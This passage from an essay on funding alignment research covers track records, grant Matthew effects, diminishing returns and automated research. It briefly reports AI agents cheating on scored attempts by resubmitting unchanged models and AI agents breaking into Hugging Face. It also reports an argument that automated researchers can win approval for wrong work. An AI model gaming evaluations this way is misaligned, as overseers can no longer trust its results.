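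When the same people keep succeeding, they may be better at research, or an early success may have brought them money, students and attention that helped produce the later ones. Sociologists call the second process cumulative advantage, or the Matthew effect. The difference matters because a funder has to find ability, but can create these advantages for almost anyone by giving them money.

### How many papers reveal a good researcher?

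Sinatra, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*, followed 2,887 physicists with careers of at least 20 years and counted the citations each paper had received after ten years. A physicist's most-cited paper was equally likely to be the first, the last or any in between. Frank Wilczek won a Nobel Prize for his first paper, and John Fenn won one for work he published after Yale had forced him to retire. Most physicists published their most-cited paper in their first 20 years, but the timing of these papers looked the same when Sinatra and colleagues shuffled the citation counts within each career, so it depended only on when people published most.

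Sinatra and colleagues first tried to explain this with a lottery in which every paper by every scientist has the same chances. The lottery failed, because it could not reproduce the link between a scientist's best paper and the average of their other papers. They then proposed that a paper's citations *c* are

*c* = *Q* · *p*

where *p* is luck, drawn afresh for each paper from the same distribution for everyone, and *Q* is a factor that belongs to the researcher and stays constant. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, log *Q* + log *p*, so the two variances add up. Sinatra and colleagues estimated them at 0.21 for log *Q* and 0.93 for log *p*. Luck therefore explains about 82% of the variation between single papers, and the researcher 18%.

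The shrinkage formula needs only these two numbers. A record of *n* papers gets a weight of

*w* = 0.21*n* / (0.21*n* + 0.93)

and the typical researcher gets the rest, which is like adding 4.4 average papers to everyone's record. In the running example, the prior for an agenda counts for four results, so a researcher's papers and an agenda's early results need about the same amount of shrinkage.

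| Papers | Weight on the record | Chance that the better of two records belongs to the better researcher | True *Q* probably lies within a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 50% | 2.5 |
| 1 | 18% | 64% | 2.2 |
| 3 | 40% | 72% | 2.0 |
| 10 | 69% | 81% | 1.6 |
| 20 | 82% | 86% | 1.5 |
| 50 | 92% | 91% | 1.3 |

An alignment researcher with three papers could easily be half or twice as good as the estimate, a range not much narrower than before anyone read the papers. Sinatra and colleagues say that the error in *Q*, their measure of a researcher's ability, drops below 10% after 20 papers. Their variances suggest a typical error nearer 20%, but 20 papers are still far more informative than three.

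A funder should judge researchers by their average paper rather than their best one. If two researchers have the same *Q* but one has written three papers and the other 20, the second researcher's best paper will typically have about 2.7 times as many citations as the first's, only because the second has written more papers.

The table probably understates how much can be learned from a beginner's first three papers, because Sinatra's main sample leaves out people who quit science early, and *Q* is likely to vary more when they are included. On the other hand, the model uses citations after ten years, and an alignment researcher's three papers may all be less than two years old. All three may also have been written under the same supervisor. *Q* hardly changed when Sinatra and colleagues left out any one collaborator, but the scientists they studied had long careers and many coauthors.

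*Q* may also reflect a good university or some other lasting advantage rather than talent, and Sinatra and colleagues note that the mathematics would be the same. *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021) offers an explanation that doesn't involve talent. In an updated version of an older model, scientists cite a few papers at random and copy some of the references in them, which could also produce careers with many highly cited papers. This gives funders a reason to have someone read the papers as well as count their citations.

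*Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (Liu et al., 2018) relaxes the assumption that a researcher's factor never changes. In its model, the factor rises for a limited period, called a hot streak, and then falls back. A streak can begin anywhere in the sequence of works, and people produce works at about the same rate during a streak as at other times. A researcher's best paper can therefore still come at any point, but their other good papers tend to come close to it. Three strong papers in two years may mean that a researcher is in a streak, which may end before a five-year grant does.

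### What winning a grant does by itself

Successful researchers win more grants, so comparing all winners with all losers can't separate merit from the effect of the money. Several economists and sociologists have instead compared people just above a funding line with people just below it. Suppose a funder ranks 100 applicants and can pay for 20. The 20th and 21st have nearly the same score, and slightly different reviewers might have swapped them. Over many competitions, the people in 20th place should be about as good as those in 21st, so if they do better afterwards, it is because they won the grant. Kaniel and Parham used the same logic to compare mutual funds in tenth and eleventh place.

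In *The Matthew effect in science funding*, Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018) compared narrow winners and narrow losers of the main Dutch grant for recent PhDs, worth €250,000. Over the next eight years, the winners received more than twice as much from later competitions as the losers, a difference of about €180,000. They were also more likely to have become full professors (28% compared with 19%).

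Part of the reason was that narrow losers were less likely to apply for the next grant up. Only 40% applied, compared with 59% of narrow winners. Overall, 10% of the narrow losers and 26% of the narrow winners won the grant, so the success rates among applicants were about 25% and 44%. If the losers had applied as often as the winners and still succeeded 25% of the time, the gap would have been roughly a third smaller.

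Winning an award didn't measurably improve applicants' research. Applicants just above and just below the funding line showed no measurable difference in publications, citations or a combined index of the two, either before or after the award. Bol and colleagues therefore question whether funders should show reviewers an applicant's earlier awards.

The effect on later funding is smaller elsewhere. *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding* (Traag, Brady and colleagues, 2025) examined 109,624 applications to 14 programmes run by six funders in Europe and North America. Among all applicants, 26% of early winners later won another grant, compared with 15% of early losers. Among those near the funding line, the figures were 20% and 18%. Most of the overall gap therefore came from differences between applicants, and the effect of winning itself came mainly from winners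 applying again more often. The Dutch effect may be larger because young Dutch scientists depend heavily on one programme. Alignment researchers may be in a similar position, since Coefficient Giving supplies about half of the field's grants.

*The Effects of Research & Development Funding on Scientific Productivity* describes how Jacob and Lefgren (2011) used a funding-line comparison to study research output, drawing on applications to the NIH between 1980 and 2000. *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* (Stavropoulou and Viney, 2026) reports their finding that a grant of roughly $1.7 million led to only one extra publication over the next five years. Stavropoulou and Viney found a similar result in their own study of 814 finalists for early-career awards from Britain's Medical Research Council. Winners later raised more money but did not publish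 more, and only the women among them were cited more than similar applicants who lost. This study had no sharp funding line, so it adjusted for age, publications and other recorded differences, which is less convincing because applicants may also differ in unrecorded ways.

These studies measure the effect of winning one competition when others exist, so they don't show that research money achieves almost nothing. Rejected applicants often find money elsewhere. In another set of NIH data, the grants were worth $1.3 million on average, but over the next five years narrow winners received only $270,000 more from the NIH than narrow losers who stayed in the system. An alignment researcher with fewer places to apply could lose much more by being turned down.

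Winning a grant raises the chance of further grants more reliably than it improves the research. A funder should therefore give little weight to past grants and much more to the work itself.

### Does early rejection make researchers better?

*Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) compared junior scientists who narrowly won or narrowly missed an NIH grant between 1990 and 2005. Over the next five years, 16.1% of the papers by those who missed were hits, meaning that they ranked in the top 5% for citations in their field and year, compared with 13.3% for the winners. Both groups published about the same number of papers.

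But these figures cover only people who stayed in the NIH system, and a near miss raised the chance of leaving it permanently by about 12.6 percentage points. If weaker scientists were more likely to leave after a rejection, those who stayed would look better even if they had learned nothing from it.

Wang and colleagues tried to rule this out by tilting the comparison in the winners' favour. They removed winners with many papers but few hits until both groups had lost the same share of people. The near-miss group still did better, so the researchers concluded that failure itself had probably helped.

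Traag and colleagues doubt that narrowly missing a grant improves scientists' later work. Rejected scientists may reapply only when their recent papers have done well, while winners reapply regardless. Removing the weakest winners can't correct for this, because there may be too few winners with equally successful papers to match the rejected scientists who reapplied. When they counted all applicants near the funding cutoff, including those who never reapplied, winners and losers had about the same later citations. A public reviewer of *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding* added that the setback effect seemed to come from only one of the six funders.

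The dropout explanation is more likely, but a funder can use the result either way. Someone who narrowly missed a grant and is still publishing good work two years later is a good prospect, and a past rejection should not count against them.

### Early winners in venture capital

Mutual funds that beat the market rarely keep doing so, even when their managers have skill. Private equity funds, which buy whole companies or stakes in young ones, have been more consistent. *The Persistent Effect of Initial Success* (Nanda, Samila and Sorenson, 2020) reports that Kaplan and Schoar (2005) found a correlation of nearly 0.5 between the returns of consecutive funds from the same firm. That means one fund's return explains about a quarter of the variation in the next fund's return.

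Korteweg and Sorensen, in *Skill and luck in private equity performance*, give some reasons why investors can benefit from this. A firm raises its funds several years apart, so investors can't add money as soon as a good result appears, and nobody knows a fund's final return until it ends.

That delay also makes old records look more useful than they were. Harris, Jenkinson and colleagues (2020), in *Has Persistence Persisted in Private Equity?*, repeated the analysis using only the returns an investor could have seen when the firm was raising its next fund. They found little or no persistence for buyout funds, which take over established companies, and what remained after 2000 came from poor funds followed by more poor funds. Performance in venture capital, which backs young companies, still persisted. A later version of the paper, with data up to December 2020, again found strong persistence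 in venture capital and weakening persistence in buyouts.

An alignment funder can copy this test to find out whether track records would have helped it choose. It should score each past applicant's record as it stood on the day of the decision, leaving out later papers and citations.

Venture capital is also where cumulative advantage is easiest to see. According to IESE Business School (2019), Nanda and colleagues analysed 46,013 investments made between 1961 and 2008. They found that for each additional company among a firm's first ten investments that went public, the firm's later investments went public at a rate up to 8% higher, though the effect faded with time. The early successes came largely from investing in the right places at the right times, and firms that had done so once were no better at doing it again. But successful firms could join later funding rounds and larger groups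 of investors. Nanda and colleagues think the best explanation is that early success gave firms access to better deals.

A well-known alignment team may have the same advantage. Strong students apply to it first, and AI companies may be more willing to give it access to their models. An investor has no reason to care whether a firm's returns come from judgement or from access, because the investor collects them either way. A philanthropic funder does, because if a gifted student joins the famous team instead of an equally good team working on agenda B, the famous team's record improves but the field may gain nothing.

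### When methods change

A track record is most useful when the next project resembles the last. In *Tracking High-Impact Researchers Through Highly Cited Tails*, Sajindra and Ó Colgáin (2026) ranked researchers in Ireland by how often they wrote papers in the top tenth of their field for citations. Those with more than one such paper in a year tended to keep producing them. Most scientists who had won awards through peer review did much worse on this measure, and in some groups of winners the median was zero.

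That is evidence of persistence, but only over a short time, because the papers date from 2022 to 2025 and one hot streak or fashionable topic could cover the whole period. Sajindra and Ó Colgáin also gave every Irish coauthor full credit for a paper, so one strong laboratory can make all of its members look strong. As they note, citations measure influence on other researchers, which reviewers may reasonably distinguish from quality.

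Machine learning has been less stable. In *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, Bao, Lu and Li (2025) followed 5,359 researchers who had published at two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, between 2003 and 2012. Deep learning then displaced many of the methods these researchers knew. For each later year, Bao and colleagues measured how closely a researcher's new papers resembled that researcher's earlier ones, on a scale of 0 to 100.

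Before 2013, staying close to earlier work made almost no difference to citations. From 2013 on, each extra 10 points of similarity was associated with a drop of about 1.8 percentile points in a paper's citation rank, but also with about 0.3 more papers a year. A funder who counted papers would therefore have favoured the people whose work was losing influence. Previously successful researchers and those in established teams were slower to change.

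The effect is small, and Bao and colleagues can't fully separate it from other differences between people who changed direction and those who didn't. It suggests giving an old record less weight, but not ignoring it. Alignment methods have changed at least as fast. Someone who built a reputation on training sparse autoencoders in 2024 may need quite different skills for the work interpretability teams want now. The funder should ask which parts of the record depended on a particular method and which, such as careful baselines, would be useful with any method.

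### Avoiding grants that only follow earlier grants

Earlier funding can influence reviewers more than earlier research does. Stavropoulou and Viney found that, after allowing for other differences, applicants for the British medical awards who had already secured funding had about twice the odds of winning. Publications and citations made no significant difference. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* accepts that better researchers should win more often, but warns that letting past funding attract more funding can exaggerate real differences between researchers.

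When a team asks for a renewal, an alignment funder can test whether the team has been winning grants on its reputation. The funder mixes a few of the team's recent outputs with work by new and rejected applicants, removes names, affiliations and grant acknowledgements, and has readers who don't know the work score everything. If the team ranks near the top only when reviewers know who it is, it has been winning grants on its reputation. In a small field some readers will recognise the authors, so the funder should ask readers to report when they do and exclude those scores.

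Blind scoring can also add evidence to a short record by including code, replications and internal reports that nobody cites. Suppose a researcher with three papers has nine of these other outputs, each half as informative as a paper. The record then counts as 7.5 papers, and its weight rises from 40% to 63%. The gain is smaller if all of the outputs come from one project. Some may also describe failed experiments, and a funder that wants to see those has to score how well the researcher carried them out, not whether they worked.

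The scores should be averages per output, because a team with ten times the money will usually have more papers and a more impressive best one. For a large team, the funder can also divide the team's output by its spending. That comparison is rough, since some kinds of research need far more computing power than others, but it is better than giving a team credit for having a large budget.

Bol and colleagues suggest telling rejected applicants how close they came to the funding line, so that those who nearly won don't give up. This costs almost nothing. Even without a lottery, the funder can compare the later work of people just below the line with that of people just above it. One round will give too few cases, but several together may show whether the funder's first grants go to better researchers or merely make the recipients easier to fund again.

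A public reviewer of Traag's study suggested capping funding for researchers who have already won a great deal, perhaps $50 million, since they could probably raise money elsewhere. A cap suits alignment less well, because a large laboratory may be the best place for more money and one donor already supplies much of what the other funders give. Reserving part of each round for people the funder has never supported would be a milder way to keep funding open to newcomers.

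### Weighing a team against its agenda

A team's record is better evidence about the team than about its agenda. If one excellent group produces every result in an agenda, each result reflects both the group's skill and the agenda's promise. The group's work in other agendas helps to separate the two, as does other teams' work in the same agenda.

A simple way to combine them is to multiply:

value of a grant = agenda's promise × team factor × what the money buys

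The team factor is 1.0 for a typical team and comes from the team's track record after shrinkage. We multiply it by the agenda's promise because, to do much good, a project needs both a promising agenda and a team that can carry it out.

In the running example, a team with three papers from another field applies to work on agenda C. Its papers have twice the typical number of citations for their field and age, and blind readers agree that they are good. If we apply a weight of 40% and calculate in logarithms, as in the *Q* model, the team factor is 2^0.4, or about 1.3. If only half of that advantage carries over to the new agenda, the exponent is 0.2 and the factor is about 1.15.

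| Grant | Agenda's promise | Team factor | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical team in agenda B | 1.20 | 1.0 | 1.20 |
| Strong team in agenda C, skill carries over fully | 1.00 | 1.3 | 1.30 |
| Strong team in agenda C, skill half carries over | 1.00 | 1.15 | 1.15 |

The choice depends on how well the team's skill transfers, which the funder can't determine from the record. The funder could ask people who know both fields, or first pay the team for a small piece of work in C.

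When a funder uses a team's result to judge an agenda, the funder should divide the result by the same factor. If a team with a factor of 1.3 had produced agenda A's result of 2.0, the funder should treat that result as about 1.5. This would lower A's estimate from 1.20 to 1.11, before any correction for unpublished attempts. The team behind A's result has an ordinary record, so A needs no such correction. The strong applicant changes the case for one grant in C, but not the estimate for C as a whole, because most of any larger sum would go to other teams. The agenda estimates remain 1.12 for A, 1.20 for B and 1.00 for C.

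## Estimating how fast returns fall as money arrives

The estimates for the three agendas are close together, but their current funding differs much more. Other funders are giving A $40 million this year, B $10 million and C $2 million. If returns fall quickly, the next dollar could do several times more good in C than in B, even though B looks more promising.

### Why returns fall, and why they may rise at first

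Funders pay for the best projects first, so later money goes to projects they would once have turned down. Skilled people also run short, because a new researcher usually needs a mentor, and the potential mentors are the same people whose research the agenda depends on. The MATS fellowship needs nearly one mentor for each fellow. Teams also start to duplicate each other's work, as several laboratories did with sparse autoencoders in 2024. Management suffers when teams grow quickly, since the founders of a team that goes from eight people to thirty in a year may spend most of that year hiring.

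Returns per dollar can rise at first, before they start to fall. A laboratory that trains its own models has to buy a minimum amount of computing power before it gets any results. Someone has to write the software that every later team will use. A researcher working alone may have nobody to catch mistakes. An agenda's first few hundred thousand dollars may therefore achieve very little, the next few million a great deal, and the tens of millions after that progressively less.

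### Two curves for diminishing returns

Funders and economists mostly use two formulas. If *x* is the total money an agenda receives from everyone, they are

value = *s* · ln(*x*)  and  value = *s* · *x*^β

Here *s* sets the scale, and in the running example it is the agenda's promise. The exponent β lies between 0 and 1, and a lower β means that returns fall faster. The marginal return, which is the slope of the curve, is

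*s* / *x*  for the logarithm, and  *s* · β · *x*^(β − 1)  for the power curve.

On the logarithmic curve, each doubling of an agenda's funding adds the same amount of value, 0.69·*s*, whether funding rises from $1 million to $2 million or from $50 million to $100 million. On the power curve, each doubling multiplies the value by 2^β.

| Curve | Effect of doubling the money on total value | Marginal return after doubling | Marginal return after a tenfold increase |
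|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | Adds 0.69·*s* | 50% of before | 10% of before |
| β = 0.25 | Multiplies by 1.19 | 59% | 18% |
| β = 0.5 | Multiplies by 1.41 | 71% | 32% |
| β = 0.75 | Multiplies by 1.68 | 84% | 56% |

The choice of curve matters more to the invented funder than anything it has learned so far about how promising each agenda is. The table below shows how much good the next dollar does in each agenda, compared with agenda A.

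| Curve | Agenda A | Agenda B | Agenda C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 1.0 | 4.3 | 17.9 |
| β = 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.1 | 4.0 |
| β = 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| β = 1 (returns do not fall) | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.9 |

C comes last if returns don't fall at all and first by a wide margin if they fall logarithmically.

Neither formula accounts for the minimum funding an agenda needs to produce anything. The simplest fix is to call that minimum *F* and value funding of *x* at *s* · ln(*x*/*F*), or at zero if *x* is below *F*. The marginal return above *F* is still *s*/*x*, and value per dollar peaks when *x* is about 2.7 times *F*. If a new agenda needs $1 million to get started, a first grant of about $2.7 million gives the most value per dollar, while a cautious grant of $500,000 produces nothing unless other funders bring the total above $1 million.

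### The argument for logarithmic returns

In *The law of logarithmic returns*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) argues that returns should be logarithmic in any field made up of many separate, one-off problems, such as research, lobbying or industrial innovation. He supports this with data on drug approvals, on how industries' costs fall with experience, and on the past progress of research.

A simple model shows where the logarithm comes from. Suppose an agenda contains many problems, all equally valuable, whose costs are spread evenly across orders of magnitude. As many problems cost between $100,000 and $1 million as between $1 million and $10 million. In symbols, the number of problems costing about *c* is proportional to 1/*c*. Researchers solve the cheapest ones first. By the time they have solved everything up to a cost of *C*, they have spent

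∫ *c* · (*k*/*c*) d*c*, which is roughly *k* · *C*

and the number of problems they have solved is

∫ (*k*/*c*) d*c* = *k* · ln(*C*) + a constant.

Spending is proportional to *C* and progress to ln(*C*), so progress rises with the logarithm of spending.

The model gives the power curve instead if harder problems are worth more, with a problem's value proportional to *c*^β. The second integral then gives a total proportional to *C*^β. With β = 0.5, a problem that costs 100 times as much is worth ten times as much. A funder who thinks the more expensive alignment problems are more important should therefore expect returns to fall more slowly than the logarithm implies.

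Other assumptions are doubtful too. Researchers can't always tell which problems are cheap. Problems in one agenda often depend on each other, and a single tool may make twenty of them easier. The model also estimates what an agenda achieves with a given amount of money without limiting how long the work takes. A funder with $30 million to commit this year can run out of people to hire while many problems are still unfunded.

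### Evidence on the size of grants

*Big Science vs. Little Science* (Fortin and Currie, 2013) provides the most direct measurements of β. It compared the grant money of 374 university researchers funded by Canada's natural sciences council, over four years, with four measures of each researcher's impact. The exponents were as follows.

| Measure of impact | Animal biology | Chemistry | Ecology and evolution |
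|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.39 |
| Citations | 0.76 | 1.14 | 0.73 |
| Citations of the best paper | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| Number of very highly cited papers | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.43 |

Eleven of the twelve exponents are below 1, and the exception, 1.14, is not statistically distinguishable from 1. Funding explained at most 28% of the variation between researchers. Together, two researchers with average grants produced 20% more highly cited papers than one researcher with a grant twice that size.

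These exponents probably overstate the benefit of larger grants. Better researchers tend to win more money, and they would have had some of the extra impact even with smaller grants. Fortin and Currie also looked at researchers whose grants had grown from one four-year period to the next, and found no predictable rise in their output.

Aagaard, Kladakis and Nielsen (2020) reviewed the literature in *Concentration or dispersal of research funding?*, screening 3,567 articles and examining 92 closely. Most of the arguments they found favoured spreading money more widely, and many of the empirical studies showed flat or diminishing returns to larger grants. Mongeon, Brodeur and colleagues (2016) used data on researchers in Quebec to reach the conclusion in their title, *Concentration of research funding leads to decreasing marginal returns*.

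Spreading money evenly also sacrifices output if researchers differ greatly in productivity. Bertolotti, Myers and Tham (2025), in *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science*, asked American professors how much salary they would give up for more research funding or less administrative work, and inferred from their answers how productive each expected to be. By this measure, professors at the 90th percentile within narrow fields were about 29 times as productive as those at the 10th. Reallocating the existing money and time would raise output as much as increasing the budget by 40% under the current allocation. Bertolotti and colleagues call this a plausible upper bound, because it rests on professors' beliefs about themselves and on hypothetical choices. A funder would also have to identify the productive researchers, and reviewers' judgments and short track records are only rough guides.

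Returns should fall more slowly for an agenda than for a single researcher, because a funder can add new teams as well as enlarge existing ones. If the new teams were as good as the existing ones and worked on equally good problems, returns would not fall at all.

### What it costs to bring in more people

New researchers may be less able than those already in the field. The share of American workers employed in research has tripled since the 1960s. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, estimate from earnings data that researchers' average ability fell by about 49% between 1960 and 2017. They argue that economists have mistaken part of the effect of this decline for ideas getting harder to find. The decline should stop once researchers' share of the workforce stops growing.

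In a 2026 appendix, Ekerdt and Wu report that inventors whose first patent came in the 2010s received about 43% fewer citations than those who started in the 1980s, after controlling for the year of the patent. They warn that differences in experience could explain some of the gap.

Alignment research is growing much faster than American science did, but it's less clear that its newcomers are weaker than earlier researchers. Many early alignment researchers worked for low pay because they cared about the problem. The field's higher salaries and better reputation may now attract stronger people, such as the mathematicians Coefficient Giving hopes to recruit through Jacob Tsimerman's institute.

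A funder can also try to move researchers between agendas. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) measured what this costs in medicine. The US National Institutes of Health sometimes sets money aside for a chosen topic and invites applications. Myers compared each topic with scientists' earlier papers and looked at who applied. Scientists needed about four times as much expected funding to accept a topic one standard deviation further from their past work. The 2018 working paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put this at an extra $1 million a year.

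One standard deviation is a small move. Myers's appendix gives the example of a scientist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. For that scientist, one standard deviation is roughly the difference between next testing a dengue vaccine in monkeys and next testing a vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that money had far less influence than similarity on who applied.

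The grants may still be worth the money. The working paper found that the costs and benefits of directed research were about equal, but the published version reports that targeted grants attracted more productive scientists, which may more than offset the extra cost.

Switching research topics probably costs less in alignment than in biomedicine. A piece of biomedical equipment often costs over $100,000 and may be useful for only one line of research, whereas computing power can be used for any alignment agenda. But a researcher who moves from interpretability to alignment theory still has to learn a new subject. The cheapest people to recruit to agenda C will be those whose recent work already resembles it.

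### How much money can alignment research use?

Absorptive capacity is the amount of money a team or field can use well in a year. In *AI safety philanthropic capital*, Pierre Chuzeville (2026) uses a model to compare the field's capacity with the money that might arrive from the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders. Chuzeville stresses that the result is a scenario, not a forecast, because it depends on assumptions about share prices, when donors can sell, how much they give each year, which causes they choose and how fast the field can grow.

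| | Base case |
|---|---|
| Spending on AI safety in 2025, strictly defined | $0.22 billion |
| Money available in 2027 | $0.41 billion |
| Money available in 2028, and roughly every year after | $6.84 billion |
| Amount the field could use well in 2028 | $0.92 billion |
| Unused money, added up from 2028 to 2032 | about $20 billion |
| Year in which the field can use all of it | 2033 |

The jump in 2028 comes from assuming that both sources can first sell their shares that year. Anthropic's lock-ups mostly end during 2027, so its part of the money could come sooner. The size of the inflow is also uncertain. In the model, the OpenAI Foundation gives $3.17 billion a year to strictly defined AI safety, nearly 13 times what Manifund expects it to give in 2026. But the model values the Anthropic founders' pool at $78.3 billion, well below the $112 billion they have pledged.

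The starting point matters as much as the inflow, and published counts of current spending differ widely.

| Who is counting | 2025 | 2026 | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chuzeville | $0.22B | – | "Strict" AI safety |
| Coefficient Giving | $0.35B | over $1B | Its own commitments to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding |
| Manifund | $0.57B | $1.85B | All funders in its bulletin, with some money counted twice |
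| A commentator on LessWrong | – | $1.6B | Grants to AI safety nonprofits, leaving out some doubtful cases |

The last two counts have similar figures for Coefficient, $1.0 billion and $1.2 billion, and differ mainly in their figures for other funders. Chuzeville's much lower figure reflects a narrower definition, but the funding in the model for 2028 is still less than Coefficient alone expects to commit in 2026. Part of the gap arises because Coefficient counts a grant in full when it commits the money. For example, its $68 million grant to Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, covers three years.

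Suppose the field really used $0.57 billion in 2025, and its capacity then grew at the rates in Chuzeville's model, which average about 60% a year up to 2028 and 49% a year afterwards. It could use about $2.4 billion in 2028 and would catch up with the $6.84 billion in 2031. The unused money would total about $9 billion. This calculation leaves the amount available unchanged, though a wider definition of AI safety should raise that too. A large backlog is therefore plausible if the money comes, but its size depends heavily on what counts as AI safety.

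The LessWrong commentator in the table thinks the field spends too little, and guesses that another $1 billion given to AI safety nonprofits now would cut the chance of an AI takeover by about 0.15 percentage points. The commentator published no calculation for this figure and describes many of the post's figures as unstable.

This optimism is compatible with Chuzeville's backlog, because good opportunities can exist today even if the field has no way to use a sum many times larger in 2028. The commentator estimates that paying for AI safety nonprofits until AI surpasses humans would cost about $7 billion in today's money, and that more than $100 billion will be available. The $7 billion assumes that savings double every year. If they grew by 20% a year and the period lasted five years, the same spending would cost about $17 billion, still far below $100 billion.

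Funders' experience suggests that good proposals have become more common. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Zvi (2025) describes evaluating applications for the Survival and Flourishing Fund three times. He struggled to find worthy ones in 2021, found plenty in 2024, and in 2025 saw many applicants outgrowing what the fund could support. Coefficient Giving expects to keep turning down some good proposals, and says there are more promising projects than people to work on them.

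Coefficient is limited mainly by its own staff time, which is weak evidence about how fast returns fall among grantees. If grantmakers are the bottleneck, a new funder with its own staff can find good projects that Coefficient never examined. Prizes would also save staff time, since the funder pays only for finished results, but someone has to define success in advance.

### Spending now or later

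A funder who expects a large increase in alignment funding in 2028 has to decide whether to spend before it arrives. Saved money can grow, but if other funders give more each year, each dollar achieves less later. If total funding grows by a factor *G* while the funder waits, the marginal return falls to 1/*G* of its earlier level on the logarithmic curve and to 1/*G*^(1 − β) on the power curve. Waiting is better only if the savings grow by more than *G* or *G*^(1 − β), respectively.

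The LessWrong commentator estimates that funding has recently grown about 1.6-fold a year. At that rate, savings would have to earn 60% a year on the logarithmic curve, or 26% with β = 0.5, to justify waiting. Between 2027 and 2028, when funding in Chuzeville's model rises almost 17-fold, savings would have to quadruple even with β = 0.5. These figures overstate the case for spending early because the field's capacity is also growing. With more mentors and better tools, the same sum will buy more in 2028 than today.

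Coefficient Giving argues for spending early for a different reason. Organisations need time to hire and plan, so it values resources received today more than resources arriving in two years. On this view, the money spent in 2026 determines how much the field can use in 2028. Coefficient encourages its strongest grantees to ask for more, including bigger computing budgets and higher salaries. This makes sense if the expected increase in funding arrives, but otherwise the enlarged organisations will compete for money from the same few funders.

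The chance of that is hard to judge. According to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*, most of the expected new money would come from shares in the same few AI companies whose systems the grantees examine, so a fall in those shares would cut the money for everyone at once. A funder who saves in case that happens should not keep the savings in AI shares.

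The case for spending early is strongest for things that take time to build, such as trained mentors, shared software and new teams. It is weak for expanding what teams already do, especially where they are struggling to hire.

### Does AI change the curve?

Returns fall largely because skilled people are scarce. If a funder could buy research from AI models instead, returns would fall steeply only where the work still needs people.

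*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested this on ten known faults in language models, including deception, flattery and revealing private information. For each fault, five AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours reading the literature, proposing ways to retrain a small model, running the training and trying again. A separate program scored each attempt on several public tests and rejected any that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

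The agents' top method beat the untrained model for all ten faults on a test the agents had never seen, and the selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. In an early trial on a more advanced system, Claude Sonnet 5 retrained an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the retrained model scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the released model.

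As a human baseline, 28 safety researchers spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The researchers could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts, so luck inflates it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both points and do not treat the result as a direct comparison.

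These problems can't account for such a large difference in cost. An agent costs about $4 an hour, while Chen and colleagues paid their researchers $150 an hour. Five agents working for the full 48 hours cost $960, not counting the chips they train on, while a single human idea could cost $1,200.

More agents will still bring diminishing returns. On flattery, 98% of the agents' methods used the same basic technique, and on power-seeking 95% did. A funder who pays for fifty agents instead of five may get a lot of duplication. The agents also cheated in 2.4% of attempts, usually by resubmitting an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance, so someone has to pay for monitoring.

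All of this covers only faults people can already measure. Researchers first had to build and check the tests, and each attempt took about half an hour of training. Chen and colleagues expect slower progress on faults that appear only when a model works for days, and none on faults that nobody has learned to test for.

Much alignment research has no such test. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that automated research of this kind could contain systematic errors that nobody detects, because human judges can approve incorrect work. Training the agents on human feedback won't fix this, since it teaches them to win approval. Geoffrey Irving, one of the paper's authors, now leads Resolution.

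A funder can estimate how much automation helps an agenda from the share of the work that AI can do. If AI does a share *a* of the work at almost no cost, and people have to do the rest, the same people can get through at most

1 / (1 − *a*)

times as much. With 60% of the work automated, that is 2.5 times as much, and with 90% it is ten times. Checking the AI's work counts as part of the human share, so the gain can be small even when models write nearly all the code.

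The LessWrong commentator would spend most of the available money on computing power for AI research once AI is improving very fast, and tentatively expects good returns on tens of billions of dollars. The commentator isn't certain that funders could buy the computing power then, or use it well. For now, a funder can buy automated work for agendas that have good tests, and pay people to build tests for agendas that don't.

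### Estimating the curve for one agenda

**A funder can ask for budgets at three sizes.** The hypothetical funder asks the teams in agenda B what they would do if the agenda's total funding were $10 million, $20 million or $40 million, including the $10 million that other funders already provide. Outside reviewers then score each plan by how much useful work they expect from it, with the smallest plan set at 100.

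| Total money | Reviewers' score | If returns were logarithmic | If β were 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10M | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| $20M | 145 | 145 | 141 |
| $40M | 200 | 190 | 200 |

The logarithmic column starts from the first two scores and adds another 45 for the second doubling. The whole range gives β = ln(200/100) / ln(40/10) = 0.5, so the power curve fits slightly better. Teams have an incentive to make the largest budget look good, so returns probably fall somewhat faster than the scores suggest. The funder can check for this by asking each team what it would cut first, and whether it would rather have another $1 million or two experienced researchers. A team that prefers the researchers probably has enough money.

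**A funder can estimate β from what the last increase bought.** Suppose B's funding doubled from $5 million to $10 million two years ago, and its usable results rose from three a year to four. That gives β = ln(4/3) / ln(2), or about 0.4. With so few results, though, the true figure could easily be 0 or 1. The funder should therefore also look at what the team spent the money on, and leave out achievements that didn't depend on the increase. For example, Redwood Research received about $36.6 million from Coefficient in November 2025, as TNW reports, and its chief scientist later spent six days investigating how OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face. The investigation was valuable, but it relied on someone Redwood already employed, so it is weak evidence of what a larger grant would add.

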